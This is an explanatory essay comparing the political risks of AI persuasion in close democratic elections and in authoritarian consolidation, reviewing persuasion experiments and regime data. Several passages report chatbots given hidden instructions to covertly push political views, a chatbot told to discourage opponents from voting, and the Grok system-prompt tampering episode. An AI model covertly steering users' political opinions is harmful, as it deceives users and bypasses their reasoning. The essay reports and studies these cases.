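# Does AI persuasion matter more in close democratic elections or in authoritarian consolidation?

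## What would it mean for AI persuasion to matter more in one country than in another?

AI persuasion is the use of AI-generated text, speech, images or conversation to change people's political beliefs or behavior. Most research on it is about chatbots built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can argue a case and answer objections as they come up. A campaign, a foreign government, a ruling party or the company that runs the chatbot could use it this way.

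Worry about AI persuasion centres on two settings. The first is a close democratic election, where swaying a few voters can change the result. The second is authoritarian consolidation, political scientists' term for the process by which a ruler makes removal steadily less likely, whether by vote, protest or a revolt among the regime's own elite. People often raise both worries together, but they call for different evidence, and a country can be vulnerable to one danger and hardly at all to the other.

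### Persuasion, coercion and censorship

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. It treats manipulation as the harmful kind of persuasion, in which the persuader bypasses the person's reasoning instead of appealing to it. It classes coercion separately because coercion forcibly narrows a person's choices. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a paper about AI agents influencing one another, distinguishes a persuaded target, which acts because it has come to prefer the action, from a coerced one, which acts because somebody has threatened or imposed a penalty. The same distinction applies to people.

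Suppose two citizens stay home from a protest. A chatbot has convinced one of them that the organisers are foreign agents. The other hasn't changed her views but expects cameras to identify her. The effect on turnout is the same, but only the first citizen was persuaded. Surveillance works as it did on the second citizen, by deterring people without changing their views. Censorship can change beliefs, since people who never hear a fact may end up believing something different, but it does so by removing messages, and the censor doesn't need to replace them with anything persuasive.

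AI has been used for both persuasion and coercion, sometimes with the same aim. Fink-Hafner (2025), in *Alternatives to Liberal Democracy and the Role of AI*, lists deepfakes (fabricated recordings or images) that urged one party's voters in Pakistan to boycott an election, and AI-assisted mass calls that threatened Black voters in the United States. Both campaigns tried to keep people from voting, the first through dishonest persuasion and the second through coercion.

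### Four kinds of country

Any effect of AI comes on top of an institutional baseline, which is how free a country's elections, media, courts and protests already are. Researchers usually measure this baseline with data from the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which has thousands of experts score countries on hundreds of questions. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses those scores to sort 179 countries and territories into four types of regime.

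| V-Dem category | What sets it apart | Number, end of 2025 | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | Free and fair elections, plus courts and a legislature that constrain the government | 31 | 7% |
| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections, with weaker constraints | 56 | 19% |
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections, without the freedoms that would make them fair | 57 | 46% |
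| Closed autocracy | No multiparty election for the chief executive | 35 | 28% |

Measurement error could put 21 countries on either side of the line between democracy and autocracy, so the number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95.

Comparing the two worries requires grouping countries slightly differently, because the direction a country is moving in matters too. In a secure democracy, elections decide who governs and there is little democratic erosion. A democracy under strain still passes V-Dem's test, but its score is in sustained decline. Nord and colleagues find 13 of these, including the United Kingdom, Italy, Argentina and the United States. The United States lost its standing as a liberal democracy in 2025, although its elections held up. Twelve of the other 74 democracies, including Kenya and Nigeria, are in the uncertain zone, so they are not secure either.

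In a hybrid regime the opposition can win, but the ruling party has tilted the media, the money or the rules. Levitsky and Way (2010), in *Competitive Authoritarianism*, call this competition "real but unfair". They cite a scholar who compared Mexico's 1994 election, which was technically clean, to a football match in which one side had eleven players and the umpire, and the other had six or seven players.

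In this comparison, a closed autocracy is a country where no election can remove the ruler. This definition is broader than V-Dem's category of the same name. Levitsky and Way describe "hegemonic" regimes that hold elections, but with so much repression or fraud that nobody doubts the result. Their examples include Egypt and Kazakhstan, which V-Dem classifies as electoral autocracies. So there are probably more than 35 countries whose rulers cannot lose a vote, and fewer than 57 true hybrids. Our World in Data (2026) describes electoral autocracies as places where citizens have the right to choose a government but lack freedoms that would make the choice meaningful, which covers a wide range of regimes.

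### Breaking the effect into four factors

AI persuasion matters more in one country than in another if its marginal impact is larger there. Marginal impact is the difference AI makes to a political outcome, compared with the same country and the same actors without it. It is usually much smaller than the total amount of persuading that AI does. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated that an American campaign would pay $48 to $74 per persuaded voter using chatbots, against $100 by ordinary methods. A million dollars would therefore persuade roughly 13,500 to 20,800 people with chatbots and 10,000 without them, so the marginal impact is the extra 3,500 to 10,800. This assumes the campaign can find enough voters willing to talk to a chatbot, which the researchers thought much harder to scale than advertising.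 The same calculation applies to a ruler who already runs the television stations, but more of that ruler's persuasion would happen without AI.

Four things determine how much that impact matters:

1. Reach: how many people the AI's messages get to.
2. Shift: how far each of those people moves.
3. Leverage: the chance that all this movement changes who holds power, or what they can do with it.
4. Stakes: how large the consequences are, and how long they last.

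Reach and shift match the two steps in Chen and colleagues' account, where a voter must receive a message before accepting it. Reach gets less attention than it deserves. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports the result in its title, but also cautions in its discussion that exposure varies far more across pieces of digital content than persuasiveness does. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* is devoted entirely to that argument.

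Leverage depends on a country's institutions. In an election, it is the flip probability, the chance that a given shift in votes changes the winner. In an autocracy, it might be the chance that a more contented public lets a ruler scrap a term limit, or that a protest stays too small to threaten the regime. The stakes can include the loss of democracy. Nord and colleagues count 28 countries that were democracies when their current declines began, and 15 of them are no longer democracies. Breakdown need not be permanent, since about 70% of autocracies that begin to democratise succeed.

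AI persuasion matters more in one country than in another if its expected harm is greater there. Expected harm is roughly the chance that persuasion changes the outcome, multiplied by how much harm that change would do. That chance depends on the number of people reached multiplied by the average shift in their views, and on how close the contest already was. A half-point shift in the vote can decide a nearly tied election but won't change the result of a landslide.

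Arden, the first of two invented countries, is a secure democracy where a campaign's chatbots reach 5% of voters and persuade 4% of those to switch candidates, which is 0.2% of the electorate. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin between them moves by 0.4 percentage points. In this example, the shift has a 4% chance of deciding the election, and the wrong winner would cause Arden 4 units of harm before the next vote.

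Belmar is a closed autocracy. The government's assistant reaches 80% of the population and changes the minds of only 1 in 100 of the people it reaches, which is still four times Arden's share of minds changed. But those changed minds aren't counted as votes in an election. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that they decide whether the ruler survives, and that the ruler's survival does 160 units of harm because it means decades more of the same. Belmar has greater reach and stakes, while Arden has greater shift and leverage. The expected harm is 0.04 × 4 = 0.16 in Arden and 0.001 × 160 = 0.16 in Belmar. These guesses were chosen to produce a tie, and doubling any one of them would break it.

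### Three readings of "matters more"

Two people could agree on every number above and still give opposite answers to the title question, because "matters more" can refer to the chance of changing an outcome or to the harm done once the outcome has changed. AI persuasion matters forty times more in Arden by the first measure and forty times more in Belmar by the second.

The question can also be about where a safeguard would prevent the most harm. Suppose Arden passes a law that halves the chatbots' reach and so roughly halves the danger, saving 0.08 units. In Belmar, the ruler writes the laws and runs the assistant, but foreign suppliers might refuse to help and cut the danger by a twentieth, saving 0.008 units. A funder or regulator should then put Arden first, because the safeguard there prevents ten times as much harm, even though the expected harm in the two countries is the same. This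 ranking depends on how much outsiders can do about Belmar, and someone who thinks autocrats depend heavily on foreign AI companies would use a larger figure than a twentieth.

### The case for each side

The argument that AI persuasion matters more in close elections starts with how people win power in a democracy, which is by persuading voters. Argyle et al. (2025) quote a definition of democracy as government marked out by "the extent of persuasion relative to coercion". A better persuader therefore has a direct effect on who rules, and in a close election a tiny shift in votes can change the government. The tools are also improving. Chen and colleagues found the chatbots of early 2025 about as persuasive as campaign advertisements, and *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found newer chatbots more persuasive than the advertisements. An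 autocrat can ban rivals and arrest protesters, so he may gain rather little from winning over a public that cannot dismiss him.

However, elections also let countries undo their mistakes. In a very close race, each candidate usually has the support of nearly half the voters, and the loser can try again in a few years. Authoritarian consolidation removes that second chance. A ruler who controls the media can also repeat a message for years with no rival to answer it. *Polarization by Design* (2025), a theoretical model of elites who shape public opinion, predicts that cheaper persuasion would push a society under a single elite towards polarisation faster, whereas rivalry between elites could either dampen or amplify the effect. The model shows a possible mechanism but is not evidence that any ruler has used it successfully.

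Levitsky and Way (2020) argue in *The New Competitive Authoritarianism* that many autocrats tolerate competitive politics partly because they lack the coercive and organisational capacity to end it. This is a further reason to take consolidation seriously, because a technology that supplied that capacity could matter a great deal. But such capacity is mostly not persuasion. Among the 44 countries Nord and colleagues class as becoming more autocratic, 32 governments are increasing media censorship and 30 are increasing repression of civil society. The stakes in consolidation are high, but the case that changing minds contributes to it is much weaker.

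Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, doubts the premise, arguing that AI is unlikely to swing elections soon because political views are hard to move and attention is scarce. Simon sees a greater danger in elected leaders with authoritarian instincts, who don't need persuasive AI. The two settings can therefore overlap. Fink-Hafner notes that an election can speed up a slide into autocracy or check it, so a close vote in a democracy under strain might combine Arden's leverage with Belmar's stakes.

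### How to read the experiments

Most of the evidence on shift comes from randomised experiments. In one of the newest, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 Americans into three groups. One group used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks. Another used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, whenever the subject came up naturally. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Random assignment made the groups alike on average in age, party and temperament, so a later difference too big to be luck must come from the chatbot. If people had picked their own chatbots, a difference might only mean that people with certain views preferred a certain chatbot.

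Velez and colleagues report the same results in three units. On a five-point scale of agreement, the hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.05 points and the open conversation by 0.49. Because studies use different scales, researchers divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers are spread. Here it was about 1.4 scale points, which gives effects of 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations. Treated as votes on a $1,500 monthly payment, the effects are 1 and 21 percentage points. Shifts in opinion don't convert to votes at a fixed rate, since the number of votes that change depends on how many people were already close to switching sides. For votes, the 95% confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 17 to 25 percentage points for the open conversation but from −1.6 to 3.7 for the hidden persuasion, so the hidden persuasion's true effect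 on votes could be zero.

The study also shows how reach affects a result. In a survey experiment, researchers pay people to see a message or hold a conversation, so nearly everybody receives it and the result measures shift alone. In a field experiment, people behave as they ordinarily would and may never receive the message. The hidden chatbot never raised basic income with 40% of its users, and the 0.034 average includes them. If those people did not move, the other 60% moved by about 0.057 on average.

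Randomising people within one country does not show whether the result would hold in another. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, measuring how often people changed their views or acted on them. India differed from the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. Those comparisons pooled the experimental conditions, so they show that people in India responded differently overall, but not how much the AI itself added in each country. The experiments also included no setting more authoritarian than India, which V-Dem classes as an electoral autocracy.

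## How far does a conversation with an AI move political opinions?

In paid experiments, a conversation of under ten minutes with a chatbot typically moves people's opinion of a policy by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. Their preference between American presidential candidates moves much less. These figures measure only the shift in views, and researchers took most of them right after the conversation.

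### Three elections

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran much the same experiment before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Participants rated their preference between the two leading candidates on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after chatting with an AI that argued for one of the two, picked at random. The American conversations lasted about eight minutes.

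The main figures appear in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), an account from Cornell University, where one of the senior researchers works. In conversations about policy, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

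The gap between people who had talked to opposing chatbots was also about 10 points, because the two groups moved in opposite directions. In Canada, the chatbot for Mark Carney moved the average user 4.6 points towards him, and the chatbot for Pierre Poilievre moved the average user 5.2 points towards Poilievre. Each Polish chatbot had an effect of about 5.2 points. So a campaign with the only chatbot in the country could expect to move a mixed audience about 5 points per conversation. It might move people who started out against its candidate by 10 points, more than the mixed audience, because his supporters were often already near the end of the scale and had little room to move.

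The table compares the two randomised groups in each country. For Canada and Poland, it covers only the conversations in which the researchers put no special limits on how the chatbot could argue.

| Gap between the two groups | United States | Canada | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, on the 100-point scale | 2.9 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Would vote for Harris, Carney or Trzaskowski (percentage points) | 3.1 | 8.4 | 9.5 |
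| Would vote for Trump, Poilievre or Nawrocki (percentage points) | 2.2 | 9.8 | 6.3 |

The top row shows the average shift in points, which doesn't tell us how many people changed their vote. A Trump supporter who moves from 95 to 90 will still vote for Trump, but one who moves from 52 to 47 may have changed sides. An average shift of 3 points could mean that everyone's support fell slightly and nobody switched, or that 3 people in 100 moved from one end of the scale to the other. A referee raised this concern in the reviews that the journal published with the paper, under the manuscript title *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025).

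The other two rows are a better guide, because they show how people said they would vote if the election were that day. After talking to the Harris chatbot, about 2 more people in 100 said they would vote for Harris than had said so beforehand. For the Trump chatbot, the gain for Trump was about 1.4 in 100. Some of these people may have been undecided or planning to stay home, so a gain for one side was not necessarily a loss for the other. People also may not vote the way they said they would minutes after a conversation.

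In their reply to the referees, the researchers suggested that the Americans moved so little because they had already heard a great deal about Trump, and a fair amount about Harris, so a few more facts made little difference. A smaller experiment in Massachusetts supports this by showing that Americans could be persuaded on a subject they had thought less about. In the week before the same election, 501 people talked to chatbots about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among those without a strong view, the "yes" and "no" chatbots produced a gap of 23 points. Strong opponents who talked to the "yes" chatbot ended up 15 points more favourable than strong opponents who didn't. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* adds that people who knew less about politics were the easiest to move.

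The topic of conversation explains only a little of the difference. Some of the American conversations were about the candidates' personalities, and these were less persuasive, but the gap for policy conversations alone is still only about 3.8 points. One referee wondered whether polarisation or a two-party system was responsible. Three elections are too few to rule that out, though neither explains the Massachusetts result as well as prior exposure does. If prior exposure is the right explanation, each conversation with a chatbot moves opinions least in the contests people worry about most, and more in referendums and obscure races.

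### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, looked for the causes on a much larger scale. They had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, and compared their opinions afterwards with those of people who'd had no persuasive conversation. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes, although participants could collect their basic fee after two turns.

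Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that a conversation with an AI moved people's political opinions more than reading a message it had written. A 200-word message by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people about 3 points further. For the larger GPT-4.5, the message moved readers by 6.9 points and a conversation added 3.6.

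Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added only about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. The gains were even smaller for written messages. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) found that the leading models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size.

Post-training mattered more. This is the training that shapes how a model behaves in conversation, after it has learned from a huge body of text. Two releases of GPT-4o, similar in size but with different post-training, differed by 3.5 points. That is more than the researchers' curve predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

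Hackenburg and colleagues also tried training for persuasion directly. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies, and a second model, trained on 56,000 earlier conversations to predict persuasiveness, picked the most promising one. This added 2.3 points to the effect of openly available models. A model small enough to run on a laptop went from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 release of GPT-4o. The leading commercial models gained only 0.6 points. A party or government could therefore take a free model and close much of the gap itself, even if the big AI companies tried to keep persuasive chatbots from people who would misuse them.

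The chatbots' instructions also made a difference. The researchers randomly gave each chatbot one of eight strategies. Models told only to "Be as persuasive as you can" moved people by 8.3 points, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Some strategies well regarded by campaigners did worse than the plain instruction, including moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's own values.

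Information density, which Hackenburg and colleagues define as the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation, seemed to explain much of this. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and differences in density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between the versions they tested. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and fewer than 10 otherwise. However, the researchers didn't vary the number of claims on its own, and telling a model to use more facts may also change other things about the conversation.

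Lin and colleagues also told some of their chatbots to avoid facts. The gap between the opposing groups fell from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. Without facts, the chatbot for the Polish candidate Karol Nawrocki moved his own supporters 3.3 points towards his opponent. But as a referee objected, the instruction removed more than facts. It also forbade rational argument and critical thinking, so these results can't be attributed to the lack of facts alone.

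### Newer models and a conflicting result

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le used the same fact-heavy instruction as Hackenburg and colleagues and found no overall increase in persuasion. Their two experiments, in August and November 2025, covered seven models and two American issues, a $15 minimum wage and cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants. They measured the percentage of people who supported the chatbot's side afterwards, so their results can't be compared directly with points on a 100-point scale.

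In the November experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised support for its side by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. The margins of error on these averages overlap, but the order was the same on both issues. When the prompt asked for facts, Claude's effect rose from 17.4 points to 20.3, while GPT-5's fell from 20.4 to 11.0. GPT-5 with a plain instruction was therefore as persuasive as Claude with a factual one, so any ranking of the models by risk would depend partly on the prompts used.

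Chen, Kalla and Le also had an AI rate 4,790 conversations for the tactics the chatbots used. Urging people to do something concrete had the strongest link with persuasion, while citing sources and numbers had no clear link. This is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison, because chatbots may urge action mainly when people are already being persuaded. Together, though, the two sets of results suggest that piling up facts does not always make AI more persuasive. It worked on British participants with models available up to early 2025, but later backfired with at least two OpenAI models.

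It is fairer to compare chatbots with other messages tested in the same survey than with advertising in real campaigns. When Chen, Kalla and Le showed paid participants an immigration advertisement and asked about the policy straight away, support rose by 13.5 points. Chatbots in the same survey raised it by an average of 20.3 points, about one and a half times as much. On the minimum wage, the chatbots averaged 13.6 points against the advertisement's 5.9, although the 5.9 comes from an earlier experiment because the video failed to play. All these shifts are far larger than the effect of real political advertising on vote choice, which Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put at under one percentage point. But policy opinions are easier to move than votes, and almost any message looks powerful in a survey.

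### What persuasion costs in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the 466,769 claims chatbots made in their British conversations as accurate. They did most of the checking with an AI whose ratings closely tracked those of professional fact-checkers. But the changes that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a chatbot with every setting chosen for persuasion would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among those who initially disagreed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

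The false claims may not be what persuades people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make information up, its share of false claims rose slightly and it became no more persuasive. According to Waldron, David Rand, a senior author of both papers, suspects that a chatbot pressed to make more and more claims eventually runs out of true ones. Fact-checking what chatbots say would therefore protect people from false beliefs without removing much of the persuasion. A chatbot can also mislead people with true statements by leaving out other relevant facts.

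In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots arguing for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for the left-leaning one.

### Does it help to know the listener?

Personalising an AI's arguments seems to add little to their effect so far, despite the common fear that an AI with data on each voter could find the argument that works on that person. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some chatbots the participant's initial opinion and their reasons for it, and in some versions they also used details such as age, gender and party. Averaged over every method, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of about 8.5, and no method added more than 1 point. In Poland, Lin and colleagues found no clear loss of persuasion when they removed most of the personalisation, although their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate loss.

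Part of the reason may be that any conversation is already somewhat personal. If a voter complains about rents, the chatbot can talk about rents without a file on them. The experiments show that a short profile adds little to that, but not what years of someone's messages, purchases and movements would add. A security service is more likely than a campaign to have those records. Still, a gain of 0.43 points is little encouragement for a government hoping to use its records for persuasion.

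### What remains after a month

Much of the effect fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned some of their participants again a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, so a 9-point shift had shrunk to 3 or 4 points.

The American evidence is shakier. Lin and colleagues went back to their participants after more than a month and estimated that about a third of the change in candidate preference had lasted. They based this on how well each person's immediate change predicted their later one. But the gap between the two randomised groups had shrunk to about a quarter of its original size, which is well under 1 point and too small to distinguish from zero.

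The fading of a conversation's effect matters less to a campaign than to a ruler, because a campaign knows the election date and can save its conversations for the final week. A ruler who wants lasting acquiescence has to keep renewing the effect, which requires people to keep coming back to talk politics. Studies of single conversations can't show whether the effects of repeated ones add up. The only long trial described so far, an eight-week test of hidden persuasion by Velez and colleagues, is not encouraging for would-be persuaders.

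### Changing minds and getting people to act

Opinions have political consequences mainly when people act on them. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. A comparison group talked to an AI about something non-political.

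The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The conversations in the second experiment also made people 6.1 points more likely to give money to the organisation behind it.

A chatbot's record of changing opinions appears to be a poor guide to how well it will get people to act. One experiment tested 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and the other tested eight persuasion strategies. The correlations between how much each version raised support for a petition and how much it increased signing were 0.05 and 0.18, neither distinguishable from zero. The fact-heavy instruction was among the best at raising support but the worst of the eight at collecting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the tactics. With only eight strategies,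 all fairly similar in their effect on signatures, the second experiment could have missed a modest link.

The explanation seems to be that the chatbots affected different people in different ways. Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who had. Someone who already favours nuclear disarmament can't become much more supportive, but may never have got round to signing anything, so a nudge and a link are enough. An opponent needs reasons first, and a good argument may move him from strongly against to mildly against, but he still won't sign.

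Converting an opponent who was going to vote changes the margin by two votes, while getting a supporter to vote who would otherwise have stayed home changes it by one. In the American experiment by Lin and colleagues, the pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump supporters' stated likelihood of voting by 2.6 points, and the pro-Harris chatbot raised Harris supporters' by 2.4. The effect was larger among people who weren't already certain to vote. In Canada, neither chatbot had a clear effect on its own side's turnout overall.

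The researchers also told the American chatbots to discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting, but this failed. Stated likelihood of voting didn't fall in either group, although most people started at or near 100 and had plenty of room to fall. It was a weak test, because the same chatbot was also trying to win those people over to its candidate, and Vargiu and Nai pointed out in their referees' report that the two aims conflict. Still, the study shows no sign that chatbots can keep opponents at home, which is what an insecure ruler most wants from persuasion.

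### Nearly all the numbers come from democracies

Every effect size in this section comes from the United States, Canada, Poland or Britain. Akbulut and colleagues report results from India, but these don't isolate the AI's own effect. We therefore can't assume that a 10-point effect in Poland would be the same size in Egypt.

Signing a petition under one's own name takes a minute in Britain but can bring a visit from the police in some other countries, so the 19.7-point effect may not appear there at all. Persuasion is also harder to measure in those countries, because a person who suspects that the government can read the conversation may report the approved opinion afterwards without having changed her mind, and be counted as persuaded.

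If Americans barely changed their opinions because they had already heard the information, then a state chatbot that repeats the evening news should barely change its audience's opinions either. A chatbot that provided censored facts would give people far more new information, and might hurt the regime more than the state chatbot helps it. This is a guess based on experiments in freer countries, and it assumes that people would believe the chatbot over the television.

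## How much of that effect survives outside the laboratory?

The evidence so far suggests that only a small part of the effect survives outside the laboratory. In the eight-week trial described earlier, a chatbot's hidden bias moved opinion about a tenth as far as one open conversation did. Some of the reasons for this drop could disappear as people's use of chatbots changes.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

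In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller described two steps, in which a person has to receive a message before accepting it. Reach corresponds to the first step and shift to the second.

Survey experiments guarantee the first step by paying people to take part. Outside a survey, most people will never discuss immigration with a chatbot.

People who follow politics closely receive the most political messages, but they also tend to have firm views already. Velez and colleagues likewise expect that chatbot users who bring up politics are probably the hardest to persuade. If so, multiplying the average survey effect by the share of people reached would still overestimate the real effect.

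### What campaigns achieved before AI

Long before chatbots existed, political messages had much less effect outside surveys than in them. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 field experiments and found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate. They also ran nine experiments on personal contact and again found an average effect of zero.

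"The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections" found persuasion in only two rare circumstances. In one, a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and a campaign had invested unusually heavily in identifying persuadable voters. In the other, campaigns contacted voters long before election day. Researchers measured that effect immediately, as most chatbot experiments do, but it later faded.

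Low reach is only part of the explanation. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 experiments in which they showed campaign advertisements to survey participants, so participants were almost certain to see them, and the effects were still small. *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* later corrected eight numbers in the paper without changing its conclusions. Those experiments concerned candidates, and the American chatbot experiments also found that people's views of well-known candidates are hard to change even when people are paying attention.

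Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) used election results instead of survey answers. They randomised where digital advertisements ran and compared the Democratic vote share between precincts. The advertisements were viewed more than 1.1 million times. The effect was again small, and the estimate was reasonably precise.

None of these experiments tested a chatbot that could answer a voter's objections, so we can't tell from them what AI will do. Still, any forecast should start from the small effects they found.

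### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

Velez and colleagues tested a chatbot in conditions much closer to ordinary use. They emailed almost 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, inviting them to try an assistant with web search, voice and file upload, much like commercial ones. About 4,400 enrolled. For the first four weeks, participants did paid tasks on it, such as planning trips, and they could import a summary of their preferences from the chatbot they normally used.

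In August 2026 the researchers randomly assigned active users to the three groups described earlier, which got an ordinary chatbot, covert arguments about universal basic income, or one open argument at the end. Users in all three groups earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

In the hidden instruction, the researchers told the model to add one or two sentences for or against basic income when a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes or automation. The model could do this at most once per conversation, and only where the remark fitted naturally. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have settled views on it and because it relates to many everyday subjects.

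The researchers expected nearly everyone in the covert group to come across the argument, but after five weeks only a third had seen basic income mentioned. They then added an economics story to the platform's daily news digest and put suggested economic topics on its home page for all three groups. Over the eight weeks, the chatbot raised basic income at least once with 60% of the people it was meant to influence. The figure was 65% for those it was meant to win over to the policy, who averaged 3.0 such conversations each, and 56% for those it was meant to turn against it, who averaged 1.8.

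| | Covert argument, eight weeks | Open argument, one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Median words per conversation in sentences naming basic income | 54 | 212 |
| Increase in users' rating of the chatbot as "trying to persuade" (standard deviations) | 0.13 | 1.55 |

The covert effect was smaller partly because fewer people received the argument, but mostly because the argument moved those people less. By a stricter count, which required the chatbot to argue its assigned side, not just mention the policy, the instruction got the argument to about half of the participants. If limited reach had been the only problem, the covert effect would have been about 0.18 standard deviations, half the 0.36 found after the open conversation, but it was far smaller. Velez and colleagues estimate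 that people who did receive the argument moved by 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth as far as people moved after the open conversation.

The effect is probably weaker partly because it fades. A remark made in August had weeks to wear off before the final survey, whereas the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. Among people whose chats had offered an opening for the argument in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimate for those who received it rises to 0.14. This group wasn't chosen at random, so the comparison is only suggestive. Even 0.14 is only about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect, most likely because two sentences in an answer about household budgets persuade less than a sustained argument.

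Repeated persuasion didn't increase the effect either. The researchers used each person's conversations from before the experiment to predict how many opportunities the chatbot would have to persuade them. The third of participants with the most predicted opportunities had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their views shifted no more. Weekly surveys also showed no cumulative effect. This is some evidence against the idea that a familiar assistant gradually persuades people through repetition, but even the top third averaged fewer than two persuasive conversations in eight weeks, and daily exposure could work differently.

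A side experiment on the same platform is less reassuring. In July, before the main trial, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. It had hidden instructions to argue to some of them that social media is good for mental health, and it gave the rest a balanced account. The chatbot's argument moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. About nine weeks after the researchers removed the instructions, the difference was 0.03 and no longer distinguishable from zero.

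Covert bias therefore had a substantial effect when people were already discussing the subject. With basic income, the chatbot had to wait for a chance to bring the subject up. Voters with a ballot to fill in may raise the election themselves, so the social media experiment is the better guide to their situation, even though the researchers paid for those conversations too.

### Users noticed, a little

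People in the covert group were slightly more likely to say the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Each difference was between 0.12 and 0.14 points on a five-point scale. However, their trust in the platform was no lower, and they sent about as many messages as everyone else. Because they were paid to use the chatbot, the trial can't show how many would have stopped using it without payment.

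Velez and colleagues conclude that a company faces a trade-off, because quiet persuasion does little while stronger persuasion is easier for users and outside auditors to detect. Users may also like stronger persuasion less. The researchers took 437 messages that had prompted a covert remark and generated an openly persuasive reply to each. A model trained to predict users' preferences scored the covert reply higher in 67% of the pairs.

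Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was blatantly steered in May 2025, when, as Velez and colleagues recount, it began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the company's standing instructions for every conversation. Whoever made the change, a single edit altered what Grok told large numbers of people, without any retraining. It became a public embarrassment almost immediately because the claims had nothing to do with what users had asked. The episode shows how easily someone with access can steer a chatbot, but we can't tell from it whether any users came to believe the claims.

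A company that fears losing customers has a reason not to try this. That reason is weaker where users have no other chatbot, or where the owner cares more about politics than revenue.

### Could the trial be misleading?

The estimate could be too high or too low. Velez and colleagues point out that their study made persuasion easier than it would normally be. They chose a subject on which opinions should be easy to move, paid people to keep chatting, and changed the platform to encourage talk about economics. They expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election. The chatbot would also have had fewer chances to persuade people on other subjects. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, compared with 0.7% for the war in Iran, 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion.

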